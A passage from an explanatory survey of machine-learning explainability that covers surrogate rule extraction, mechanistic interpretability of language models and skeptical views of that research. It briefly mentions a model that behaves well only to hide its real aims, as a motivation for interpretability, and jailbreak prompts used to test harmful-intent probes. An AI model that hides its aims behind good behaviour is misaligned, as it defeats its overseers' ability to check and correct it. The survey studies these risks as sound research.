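5. When no merge helps, it discards the least faithful rules. A default answer handles any record that no rule covers.

The four-line loan tree can illustrate the third step. Suppose one local rule refuses people with an income below $30,000 and debt of $8,000 or more, and another refuses people with an income below $25,000 and debt of $5,000 or more. Both rules refuse, so GLocalX merges them by taking the wider range for each column. The merged rule refuses people with an income below $30,000 and debt of $5,000 or more, which is the second line of the tree. GLocalX drops any column that appears in only one rule, which shortens the merged rule but can make it too general.

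Suppose one rule refuses anyone who earns $30,000 or more and has been employed for under two years, while a less faithful rule approves anyone who earns $20,000 or more and owes less than $5,000. They conflict over someone who earns $42,000, has no debt and has worked for one year. GLocalX leaves the more faithful rule unchanged and removes the first rule's income range from the second, which now approves only people who earn between $20,000 and $30,000 and owe less than $5,000. This resolves the conflict, but the second rule no longer approves debt-free high earners who have worked for ten years, so another rule has to cover them.

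Setzu and colleagues tested GLocalX on US census data about income, data on defendants from the COMPAS investigation, German credit data and Italian tax records used to detect fraud. They compared it with a decision tree limited to four levels, trained on the same model's outputs:

| Data | Opaque model | Rules from GLocalX | Fidelity | Rules in the small tree | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
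| Income | Neural network | 5 | 91.2% | 28 | 90.8% |
| Income | Random forest | 10 | 90.2% | 26 | 93.5% |
| Defendants | Neural network | 3 | 75.9% | 30 | 78.0% |
| Defendants | Random forest | 6 | 87.0% | 30 | 88.6% |
| Tax fraud | Random forest | 26 | 85.4% | 28 | 83.6% |
| German credit | Random forest | 2 | 78.6% | 28 | 79.6% |

GLocalX's main achievement is producing short explanations. For the neural network trained on the income data, it reduced 6,838 local rules to five, while an unrestricted decision tree needed 1,068 rules for a fidelity of 91.7%. But its three rules for the network trained on the defendant data mispredict that network's output a quarter of the time, which is close to the "too crude" failure the Pisa group wanted to avoid.

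Short rules make mistakes easier to spot. One of the six printed rules for the defendants' random forest predicts that men under 45 with at least four prior offences will not reoffend. But Setzu and colleagues report that the people covered by the "will reoffend" rules had 9.89 prior offences on average, against 2.75 for the others. The printed labels may be the wrong way round, which nobody could have noticed from the fidelity of 87%.

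### Rankings and effect plots

Many analysts settle for a summary of the model, such as a ranking of its columns, instead of a simpler copy. The most common way to rank columns is permutation importance. The analyst measures the model's accuracy, shuffles the values in one column across the rows, and measures the accuracy again. If accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, the column has an importance of 20 percentage points.

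For the loan tree, we again assume that all eight combinations of income, debt and years employed are equally common, and that the tree is always right. Half the time, shuffling income changes whether an applicant counts as a high earner, and this changes the decision for half of the combinations, so accuracy falls to 75%. Shuffling debt or years employed gives the same result, so all three columns tie with a drop of 25 percentage points. Unlike the single-column curves in the additive version of this tree, the ranking correctly shows that income matters, but it doesn't show how.

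Correlated columns cause a more serious problem. Here are two applicants before and after an analyst shuffles years employed:

| Applicant | Age | Years employed | Years employed after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | 1 | 33 |
| B | 58 | 33 | 1 |

After the shuffle, Applicant A started work eleven years before she was born. The model never saw anyone like this in training, so its prediction could be almost anything, but it still counts towards the column's importance. Lee and colleagues found the same fault in Kernel SHAP's scores for age and life stage. Importance can also be too low. If a table lists both yearly and monthly income, a model can use one while the analyst shuffles the other, so both may look unimportant.

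Effect plots give more detail than a ranking because they show how the prediction changes across a column's range. The classic version is the partial dependence plot. To find its height at 33 years employed, the analyst sets that column to 33 for every applicant and averages the predictions. This creates the same impossible rows, such as a 22-year-old with 33 years of employment. The curves can also be a poor copy of the model. When Tan and colleagues added up such curves to imitate a network trained on loan data, the typical gap was 3.85, compared with 1.74 for the distilled curves.

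Accumulated local effects avoid most of the impossible rows by making only small changes:

1. The analyst divides the column into intervals, such as 32 to 34 years employed.
2. For each interval, she takes only the applicants whose real value lies in it.
3. She sets their value first to the lower end and then to the upper end, and averages the change in the prediction.
4. She adds up these average changes from the lowest interval to the highest, which gives a curve.

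Only people who have actually worked about 33 years affect the curve at that point, and nearly all of them are over 45. Someone has to choose the intervals, and each one needs plenty of data. The method can still fail when correlations are very strong. A single curve also can't show an interaction. For the loan tree, for example, the income curve is flat under both methods because crossing $30,000 helps as many applicants as it hurts.

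### When 94% fidelity explains nothing

Suppose that a model rejects 60 of 1,000 applicants and an auditor wants to know why. One copy approves everybody. Another is a short rule list that identifies most of the rejections but also rejects some people whom the model approves:

| Copy | Rejections it reproduces | Approvals it reproduces | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone | 0 of 60 | 940 of 940 | 94% |
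| Short rule list | 50 of 60 | 880 of 940 | 93% |

The first copy has the higher fidelity but explains none of the rejections. Reporting fidelity separately for each type of decision reveals this problem, as does comparing every copy with one that always gives the most common answer.

That comparison could change how GLocalX's results look. Setzu and colleagues also tried a version without access to the original records. On the income data, its fidelity to the three types of model they tested was 88.0%, 87.6% and 85.4%, the same to three decimals as that of the unmerged local rules. A set of ten rules and a set of nearly seven thousand are unlikely to match so exactly by chance. Both sets may have almost always given the more common answer, but Setzu and colleagues don't report how often each model gave it. If always giving that answer scores 88.0% for the neural network, GLocalX's 91.2%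 removes only about a quarter of the disagreements that would be left.

A copy can also score well on fidelity while reproducing none of the model's mistakes, which are often what people want to explain. If a model is 95% accurate, a copy that always gives the true answer has a fidelity of 95%. *NN2Rules* (2022), a method that extracts rule lists from neural networks, therefore also measures fidelity on just the test cases that the network gets wrong.

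Fidelity also depends on the records used to measure it. A lender's model might treat applicants over 80 very strangely, but if the test set has only three such applicants, a copy that misses this behavior could still score high on fidelity. Even a copy that matches the model on every available record may use different columns to reach the same outputs, as Rudin argues about COMPAS. Checking the original model, as Tan and colleagues did with the FICO network, can resolve only one suspected difference at a time.

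### Copies of image classifiers

All the copies above explain the model in terms of the table's named columns. Images have no such columns, and *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes global explanations as practically impossible for complex models that take very many inputs.

Bologna, Boutay and colleagues (2025), in *Fidex and FidexGlo*, nevertheless wrote rules about individual pixels. They worked with convolutional networks, a common type of deep network that slides small filters across an image. Each network needs an extra layer just after the input that rounds every pixel to a limited number of levels, so the method can't explain an unmodified network. To build a rule, the algorithm starts with one training image and repeatedly adds the pixel condition that most increases the rule's fidelity. It does this for every training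 image, then keeps the rules that cover the most images, adding rules until together they cover every image.

| Task | Rules | Conditions per rule | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 6,082 | 5.5 | 96.4% |
| Telling happy faces from others | 6,765 | 4.4 | 93.1% |
| Detecting cracks in buildings | 1,104 | 14.2 | 99.3% |

Uneven class sizes don't explain these figures. Only about a quarter of the faces are happy, so a copy that always answered "unhappy" would reach a fidelity of roughly 75%, and half of the building photographs show cracks. A surrogate of a deep image network can therefore be faithful, but the length of these surrogates makes them hard to use. For its most compact neural networks, the same algorithm needed about 5 rules on a small table of iris flowers and about 14 on a small table of breast cancer data, although Bologna and colleagues point out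 that the image tasks also had far more training examples to cover.

Some of the pixel rules make sense. One crack rule covers 4,549 training images and amounts to a dark spot near the middle with a bright background. But one rule for happy faces covers only about 30 of the 28,709 training images, and one of its conditions tests a pixel that falls on the teeth in one photograph and on the lower lip in another. Extraction took about 13 hours on 128 processors, even though the algorithm ignored a random 80% to 95% of the pixels at each step to save time. Because of that randomness, another run might well choose different pixels.

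The alternative is to build the copy's explanations from objects. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a summary of work at Oregon State University, reports that the team first tried to explain whole classifiers and concluded that this wouldn't be credible without solid explanations of single images. This is close to the Pisa group's plan, and later work at Oregon State follows it. *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026) uses photographs in which people have already labelled objects such as walls, sofas and rugs. As in Rathore and Tadepalli's work, a set of objects is sufficient if the classifier keeps most of its score (here, at least 95%) when everything else is blurred.

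The search starts with a completely blurred image and reveals one object at a time, continuing with the most promising combinations. It keeps the sufficient sets from which no object can be dropped. A second algorithm then repeatedly picks the set that explains the most images in a class that are still unexplained. In one example, "wall and floor" covers 35% of the living rooms and "window, sofa and rug" 37%.

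However, "wall and floor" also covers 32% of the dining rooms, so it cannot explain how the classifier tells the two apart. Vasu and colleagues therefore also produce one ordered list of rules for all classes, in which the first matching rule decides the class. The first rule is "window, table and chair" for dining rooms. Unlike Rathore and Tadepalli's lists of bird parts, this list assigns each image to a single class, so it can serve as a surrogate.

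Each rule is sufficient in the images it came from, but the classifier isn't guaranteed to label another room with a window, a table and a chair a dining room. The rules also mention only objects that are present, so if the classifier's decision depends on there being a sofa and no bed, they can't express the missing bed. And a photograph that is blurred except for a sofa may be as unlike the network's training data as a 22-year-old with 33 years of work is unlike the data behind a lender's model.

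Labelling takes the most work. Vasu and colleagues suggest that software could outline the objects automatically, but each outline still needs a name. Other methods get their vocabulary from different sources. *Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) builds rules from neurons in a network's last layer and tests which visual concept each neuron responds to, which requires looking inside the model. *GIFT* (Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) starts from changes to an image that alter the model's decision and describes the resulting rules in words.

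Once an image has named parts, rules can also describe how the parts are arranged, which brings them closer to relational data in the strict sense. Rathore and Tadepalli tried conditions such as "the head is above the body". Rules with such conditions covered more images than plain lists of parts on their bird and car datasets, but not on ImageNet, a much broader collection of photographs.

### Questions instead of rule lists

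*GLARE* lets users question a database of the object rules that Vasu and colleagues extract. A language model trained on 24 types of question translates each question into a database query. On 500 new questions of these types, 95.2% of the answers were correct. One example asks which objects appear with sculptures in the explanations for living rooms. The answer is walls, which appear in 12 of 15 images (80%).

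On 300 questions with unfamiliar wording or of an unfamiliar type, only 35.0% of the answers were correct. The share was 12% for informal questions and zero for questions with double negatives. Nearly all of the faulty queries still ran, because the language model tended to fall back on the closest familiar type of question. A user would get a wrong answer to most such questions without any error message. These percentages measure only how well the questions were translated into queries. If the stored rules misdescribe the classifier, even a perfectly translated question will return a wrong account of it.

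### Copies of text classifiers

Surrogates for language models are rarer still. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) adapts TREPAN's approach to classifiers built on BERT, an early transformer, and uses it to study gender bias. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". A PAC guarantee means that the tree's rate of disagreement with the classifier, on cases like those it learned from, is probably below a set limit. The theory also estimates how many examples are needed for this guarantee. The algorithm can still stop early if the tree reaches its size limit, so there is still a trade-off between keeping the tree small and copying the classifier accurately.

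The method also needs a classifier with only two possible answers. A tree with a few dozen leaves can copy a yes-or-no decision, but a chatbot can produce a different paragraph for every prompt, which is far more outputs than the leaves can represent. To copy such a model, someone first has to choose a narrow question about its behaviour and a fixed set of answers. The work on language models as judges does this. The copy then describes the model's behaviour on that one task.

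## The third view: reverse-engineer the network itself

Even a perfect copy of a network's answers may not show how the network reaches them. Supporters of the third view, who work in mechanistic interpretability, treat the trained weights as a program and try to recover that program instead of imitating its outputs.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) compares reverse-engineering a network to taking apart an engine or a piece of software. Researchers split the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them. The paper defines understanding a network as being able to use its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve a practical goal such as controlling it. This requires access to the weights, which outside auditors rarely have. Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues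 that people with access can already see everything they need.

Chris Olah (2023), a researcher at Anthropic, hopes the approach will eventually work for massive networks. He thinks researchers must first deal with superposition, in which networks appear to store more learned features (patterns they represent internally) than they have neurons.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) says the aim is to "fully understand how neural networks work". He compares studying a model's outputs to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time. Understanding the network itself is more like using a debugger, which lets a programmer stop the program and inspect everything in it, and can reveal many wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks this matters most when behaviour alone can't settle a question, such as whether a model is behaving well only to hide its real aims.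 He also expects real understanding to carry over better to future models.

### A network that adds by rotation

The clearest success comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 20, the sum is 120, so the answer is 7. A person would subtract 113, but the network uses rotation:

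1. It places both numbers on a circle. On one of its circles, each step of 1 covers 14/113 of a full turn, or about 44.6°. The number 100 lands at 140.2° and 20 at 172.0°.
2. It adds the two angles and gets 312.2°. The number 7 lands at the same angle, because 113 steps always lead back to the starting point.
3. It scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The cosine is 1 if the two coincide and lower otherwise.
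4. It does the same on four other circles, where each step covers 35, 41, 42 or 52 parts of 113, and adds up the scores.

If all five circles count equally, three of the 113 possible answers get these scores:

| Circle | Answer 7 | Answer 8 | Answer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14/113 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35/113 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41/113 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42/113 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
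| 52/113 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The numbers 7 and 15 are at nearly the same point on the first circle, because they are eight steps apart and eight steps of 44.6° make almost a full turn. Their positions on the other circles distinguish them.

The network actually works with sines and cosines instead of angles. If *w* is the angle of one step, it combines the numbers *a* and *b* using two rules from school trigonometry:

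cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. When they replaced 433 of its 512 neurons with the formulas those neurons seemed to compute, the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are, rose by only 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the predictions much worse, while keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70%. A weighted sum of the five cosines also explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

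These tests go further than measuring fidelity because they check the network's steps as well as its answers. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on new sums until about 10,000 passes through the data. The account also showed that the rotation method had begun to form after about 1,400 passes, which was not visible in the outputs.

The task made the network much easier to reverse-engineer. It has only 12,769 possible inputs, so the researchers could try them all. Each input is a pair of numbers that always mean the same thing, like two columns of a table, and mathematicians already have the right tools for describing repeating patterns. Training also included a rule that keeps weights small, and without this or a similar pressure, the networks only memorised the training examples. Nanda and colleagues point out that a single circuit (a set of connected parts that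 together carry out a computation) solves the task, and that the analysis still took a lot of manual work.

The result doesn't even cover every network that can do this sum. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues named the rotation method "clock" and found other networks that had learned a different method, "pizza", or several methods in parallel. Someone who has decoded one network would still have to check the next one separately.

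### Finding parts that have names

Single neurons and attention heads (the separate attention calculations within a layer) are poor units for studying language models because, as Sharkey and colleagues report, they often respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore look for learned features that may be spread across many neurons.

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the first network's internal activity. Let *x* be the list of numbers at some point in the language model. The autoencoder computes a much longer list *f*, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds *x* from it:

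f = ReLU(Ax + b)

x̂ = Bf + d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts *A*, *B*, *b* and *d* to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σᵢ |fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which rises with the total activity of the learned features. (The columns of *B* have a fixed length, since otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty just by making *f* tiny and *B* huge.) Suppose λ is 0.1. A description with a total activity of 6 and an error of 0.5 has a loss of 1.1, while a more exact one with a total activity of 15 and an error of 0.1 has a loss of 1.6, so training would favour the rougher description. To name a learned feature, researchers read the texts that activate it most, which might all mention Texas.

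A sparse autoencoder shows what information is present at one point, but not how the network calculated it. A transcoder imitates the calculation by learning to predict the output *y* of a layer of neurons from that layer's input, so its reconstruction term is ‖y − ŷ‖² instead. Researchers can then follow the connections from one transcoder's learned features to those in later layers.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, went further with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each learned feature reads the activity at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. They trained one with 10 million features for an 18-layer language model. On average, 88 of those features were active for each token (a word or part of a word).

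They then replaced all the model's neurons with these learned features. The altered model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard, since the team had kept only those where the original was right but less than 80% confident. In the second view's terms, the altered model is a surrogate with 50% fidelity on those prompts, and it still relies on the original attention layers. So recovering the program also begins with a surrogate, although this one imitates the model's internal steps.

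### Tracing one answer

Ameisen and colleagues make up for the copy's errors by explaining one prompt at a time. They draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active learned features led to a particular next token:

1. They run the prompt and record the active learned features.
2. They fix the attention scores at the values the original model computed. Wherever the transcoder's output is wrong, they add an "error node" that supplies the difference. The corrected copy now gives exactly the original output for this prompt.
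3. They calculate the strength of each link by multiplying the activity of the earlier learned feature by the weight that connects it to the later one. An activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 give a contribution of 2.
4. They remove the weakest parts. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, but cutting about nine tenths of the nodes typically loses only about a fifth of the behaviour explained.
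5. They group similar learned features by hand and test the resulting story by suppressing or boosting those groups in the original model.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". In the graph, learned features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. The graph also shows a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identifies the state as an intermediate step.

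Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even the successful cases capture just a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some of the failures come from the fixed attention scores. When the model picks "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph mostly traces the answer back to the letter B in the question. It doesn't explain why the model attended to B, which is the interesting part. The follow-up paper *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) adds explanations of attention scores to the graphs. Other failures come from error nodes. When a request to write malware used scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the team couldn't trace what led the model to refuse.

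### Why the graphs don't add up

GLocalX could merge thousands of local rules into a few because every rule about a lender's model uses the same columns. Attribution graphs have no such shared vocabulary. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no learned feature that was active on all of them. The relevant features were each active on only some of the prompts, and larger transcoders tended to split the idea even more finely. People can group these features by hand, but then the general explanation depends on their grouping.

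The graphs also leave out inactive features, which can be just as important. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, recognising a famous name suppresses learned features for "can't answer". A graph of an answer about Michael Jordan doesn't show these features, though the model might have declined to answer if they had been active. The fixed attention scores and error nodes also differ from prompt to prompt, so each graph describes a slightly different copy of the model.

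The weights between learned features are the same for every prompt, so one could read them directly instead of using the graphs. But many of these weights are misleading. Because the features share limited space inside the network, two of them may be strongly connected even if they are never active together. Researchers call such useless or harmful connections interference weights.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied these weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights). The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" supports "utions" as the next token. In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so this connection can only make predictions worse. In normal use other parts of the network outweigh it, but someone reading the weights would mistake it for something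 the model had learned.

Turner and colleagues wrote out every connection between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs, which turned the network's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights. They could delete the 70% with the least effect on the output while raising the loss by only 0.01. But nearly half of a random sample of weights helped the model on average, which leaves tens of millions to interpret. They estimate that keeping only 90% of the total benefit would still take about 2.4% of the weights, or roughly 8 million, which is almost three times the original network's parameter count.

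Reading the weights worked better when Ameisen and colleagues restricted it to arithmetic. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the learned features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" feed into one for "say a number ending in 5". Here too, the inputs were two numbers with a fixed meaning and a limited range. For most other topics, the team found the general connections hard to understand.

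### Splitting the weights instead of the activity

A newer approach called parameter decomposition starts from the weights. It writes each weight matrix *W* (the grid of weights between two sets of numbers) as a sum of very simple pieces plus a small remainder Δ:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Given activity *x*, piece *c* multiplies each entry of *x* by the matching entry of *v* and sums the results to get a single number, v·x. It then multiplies *u* by this number and adds the result to the output. So *v* determines what the piece responds to, and *u* determines what it adds to the output. If v·x is zero, the piece adds nothing for that input, so different inputs can use different pieces.

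*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) requires that the pieces add up to the original weights, that each input need as few of them as possible, and that each piece be simple. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) puts much more emphasis on a further condition. For any input, weakening or removing the unneeded pieces in any combination should not change the output.

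This condition rules out some bad explanations. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so they look unnecessary, but removing only one changes it. Without the condition, an explanation could also use a separate piece for each training example, which would reproduce every output but explain nothing about how the network works.

It also addresses the problem of combining explanations of individual inputs. If one input needs pieces 1 and 4 and another needs pieces 2 and 4, then a network made of pieces 1, 2 and 4 should still handle both. Researchers could keep adding inputs this way until they had covered the whole model. This works only if the pieces an input doesn't need are harmless to it.

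Nobody can test every combination, so Bushnaq and colleagues train the decomposition like this:

1. A helper network estimates which pieces each token needs.
2. The training program weakens the others, partly at random and partly by searching for the combination that does the most damage.
3. It adjusts the pieces and the helper network so that the language model's output changes as little as possible, with penalties for using many pieces and for pieces that are needed too often.

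The method split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into 9,972 working pieces, leaving out only the matrices that convert tokens to numbers and back. Processing a token requires 205 of these pieces on average. Many have recognisable roles. For example, one pair detects the word "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The method also covers attention layers, which ordinary transcoders do not.

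But the results fall well short of the condition. With only the needed pieces switched on, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 8% to 12% of its training. The harmful combinations found after 20 search steps changed the outputs moderately, and those found after 320 steps changed them drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every attack, because an attacker can exploit tiny amounts of noise in pieces that hardly matter. But they don't know how much resistance is enough for explanations to add up.

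They also edited a single piece of the model by hand, which made the model complete emoticons with the letter "o". Ordinary retraining on 947 examples produced the same behaviour with fewer side effects. They admit that they chose a favourable case.

The largest models so far come with a catch:

| Work | Largest model | What the researchers split |
|---|---|---|
| *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* | GPT-2 small | One layer |
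| Bushnaq and colleagues | 67 million parameters | Nearly the whole model |
| Cao and colleagues | Qwen-3-8B, about 8 billion parameters | One weight matrix |

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the 2025 method beyond toy networks. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied this approach to Qwen-3-8B. It trained the pieces to reproduce one matrix's output instead of the whole model's, and tied each piece to a learned feature like those of a sparse autoencoder.

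To test whether the pieces were meaningful, Cao and colleagues showed a language model four texts that activated a piece and one that activated a different piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. For one matrix from Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, the language model picked correctly 62% of the time with their pieces and 20% of the time with pieces from Bushnaq and colleagues' method, which is no better than guessing.

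However, Cao and colleagues left out the training terms that favor pieces that still work when others are removed, because these terms had mixed or negative effects in their tests. Their pieces are easier to name, but there is less reason to expect explanations built from them to add up.

### What the field lists as unsolved

Researchers still don't agree on what a network's parts are. Sharkey and colleagues write that current ways of splitting a network lack solid theoretical foundations. Bushnaq and colleagues have no general measure of how simple a part is, and they mention work arguing that plain neurons may be better units than people had assumed. Turner and colleagues suspect that their tiny model would look much simpler if it were split into a different set of parts, which they haven't found.

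Identifying a network's parts also leaves open how they work together to produce its output. Bushnaq and colleagues still use attribution graphs to show how the parts interact, and nobody can calculate the model's output from these graphs alone. A graph shows how strongly one part influences another on a single prompt but not the rule connecting them, so a reader can't tell what would happen if the first part were twice as active. The team's next goal is to work out those rules. They also want to automate the analysis, since they have traced only a few behaviours by hand in a model that is tiny by current standards.

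Gao proposes two tests of progress. In one, researchers describe when each learned feature should be active, replace its real activity with the activity their description predicts, and check whether the model still works. In the other, they check that a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour by altering everything their explanation treats as irrelevant. Nanda and colleagues did something similar for a network that adds two numbers. But Gao says that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of these tests so far, so researchers have to use weaker versions.

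Gao is still optimistic, partly because of his own team's work on training language models with mostly zero weights. A person can often understand these models' circuits for simple tasks in a day, but neurons and connections picked at random from the models are much harder to interpret. Gao hopes that better tests will eventually lead to a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, but he accepts that fully understanding neural networks might not be possible.

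## The fourth view: a complete explanation is out of reach or unnecessary

Gao treats the pursuit of full understanding as a bet that may fail. Many researchers wouldn't make that bet, for one of two reasons that people often confuse. Some think no description of a large network can be both complete and short enough for a person to grasp. Others leave that question open but want research to aim elsewhere, because incomplete explanations are already useful. These opinions are independent. Someone who thinks a complete explanation is impossible may still believe that nothing less would make an AI system safe, while someone who expects one in thirty years may want usable explanations sooner.

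### Weather, brains and very large files

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an article in the online publication AI Frontiers, argue that a complete explanation is probably out of reach. Their main argument runs as follows:

1. A complex system has a huge number of parts with countless weak connections, and the whole behaves in ways that a few of the parts would not.
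2. Scientists who study such systems work with higher-level patterns. Meteorologists don't follow single molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron.
3. Large neural networks are complex systems too, and the complexity is part of what makes them powerful.
4. Researchers should therefore start from higher-level patterns in networks instead of building up from neurons and circuits.

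The second step is true of these sciences, but the reason it works for weather may not apply to neural networks. Meteorologists can ignore individual molecules because molecules of the same kind are interchangeable, so averages such as temperature and pressure are enough to predict how air will move. Training sets each weight in a network separately, and nobody knows which averages, if any, would predict the network's behavior. The argument also gives no size at which a network becomes too complex, and the network that adds by rotation was small enough for people to decode.

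Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that an explanation short enough to keep in mind could capture a leading model's behaviour. The model's weights fill terabytes, while such an explanation is about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is a reduction of more than a billion to one. If a text that short could capture the model's behaviour, they reason, engineers could probably replace the model with something far smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could recognise a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved long ago.

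Rudin also reasons that a perfect explanation could replace the model, but she concludes that people should look for such a replacement. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that one probably doesn't exist for the hardest tasks.

A paragraph is a harsh limit, though. The length argument is stronger against short summaries than against long, well-organised manuals. Nobody keeps a whole operating system in mind, but engineers can answer most questions about one by looking up the relevant part. Hendrycks and Hiscott are most convincing when they argue that a summary loses the rare cases that no simple rule covers. Failures often happen in those cases, and a surrogate with high average fidelity can miss them too.

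### The record of past methods

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to more than a decade of methods that looked promising and then disappointed:

| Method | What it seemed to offer | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Pictures of what activates a neuron, such as whiskers | Many neurons respond to several unrelated things |
| Saliency maps | The parts of an image that matter most to a decision | In a 2020 test, the maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values |
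| Reading the sentences that most activate a neuron in BERT | A clear theme for the neuron | In a 2021 study, the theme vanished on a different dataset |
| Circuit analysis of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters | A group of neurons involved in one task | It took months, and the group did worse when the task's format changed slightly |
| Sparse autoencoders | A list of the model's concepts | They lost to a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests |

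The article calls the returns "roughly nonexistent", but this record is weaker evidence about complete explanations than it looks. A saliency map explains a single output, so its failure tells us little about whether anyone could describe the whole model. The article also leaves out the attribution graphs that Anthropic published shortly before it.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao argues, by contrast, that the field is making progress. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. His team now explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team trained its models specially to be readable, so the comparison is less direct.

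*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* disputes the claim that the field has produced nothing useful. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new explanation method to find a better image classifier, and later findings about how transformers work internally led to better designs. But these successes all came from partial findings, so they don't support the case for complete explanations.

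### A simple probe against a sparse autoencoder

The last row of the table refers to an experiment at Google DeepMind, in which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with a much simpler tool, the linear probe. In March 2025 the company's interpretability researchers announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority, after spending much of the previous year on them.

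A linear probe is a one-line formula that detects a chosen property from a network's internal activity. If *x* is the list of numbers at some point in the network, the probe computes

score = w · x + b

where training on labelled examples sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Suppose the network had only three neurons and the weights were 0.9, 0 and 0.4, with *b* at zero. An activity of (1, 2, 0.5) would score 1.1 and an activity of (0.1, 3, 0) would score 0.09, so the probe would report the property only in the first case.

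Smith and colleagues tried to tell whether a user's prompt had a harmful purpose by using the activity at layer 20 of Gemma 2, a Google model with about 9 billion parameters. They trained on 4,046 prompts and kept 3,850 from other sources for a harder test. Some of the test prompts contained jailbreaks (wording meant to get round a model's refusals) of kinds not found in the training prompts. Others only looked harmful, such as an instruction to list synonyms for the key words in a dangerous request.

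They expected the autoencoder to win this harder test. A probe that could use only a few meaningful learned features, they thought, would be less likely to rely on accidents of the training data. They measured success as the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

- The ordinary linear probe, which used the network's raw activity, scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on the new kinds.
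- A probe that used the best single learned feature couldn't even fit the training prompts properly.
- Probes with about 20 learned features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse than the linear probe on new ones.
- Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity. This lowered the probes' performance by only about 0.002 on familiar prompts, but by 0.048 on new ones. The autoencoder had evidently discarded information that mattered for recognising harmful intent.

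The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoder, because it had helped clean the linear probe's training data. One of its learned features responded to question marks, which led the team to notice that all the questions in an early version of the data were harmless. They then removed this clue and others like it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that simpler methods can also find such flaws. However, Smith and colleagues mention work by Bricken and colleagues in which autoencoders had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse.

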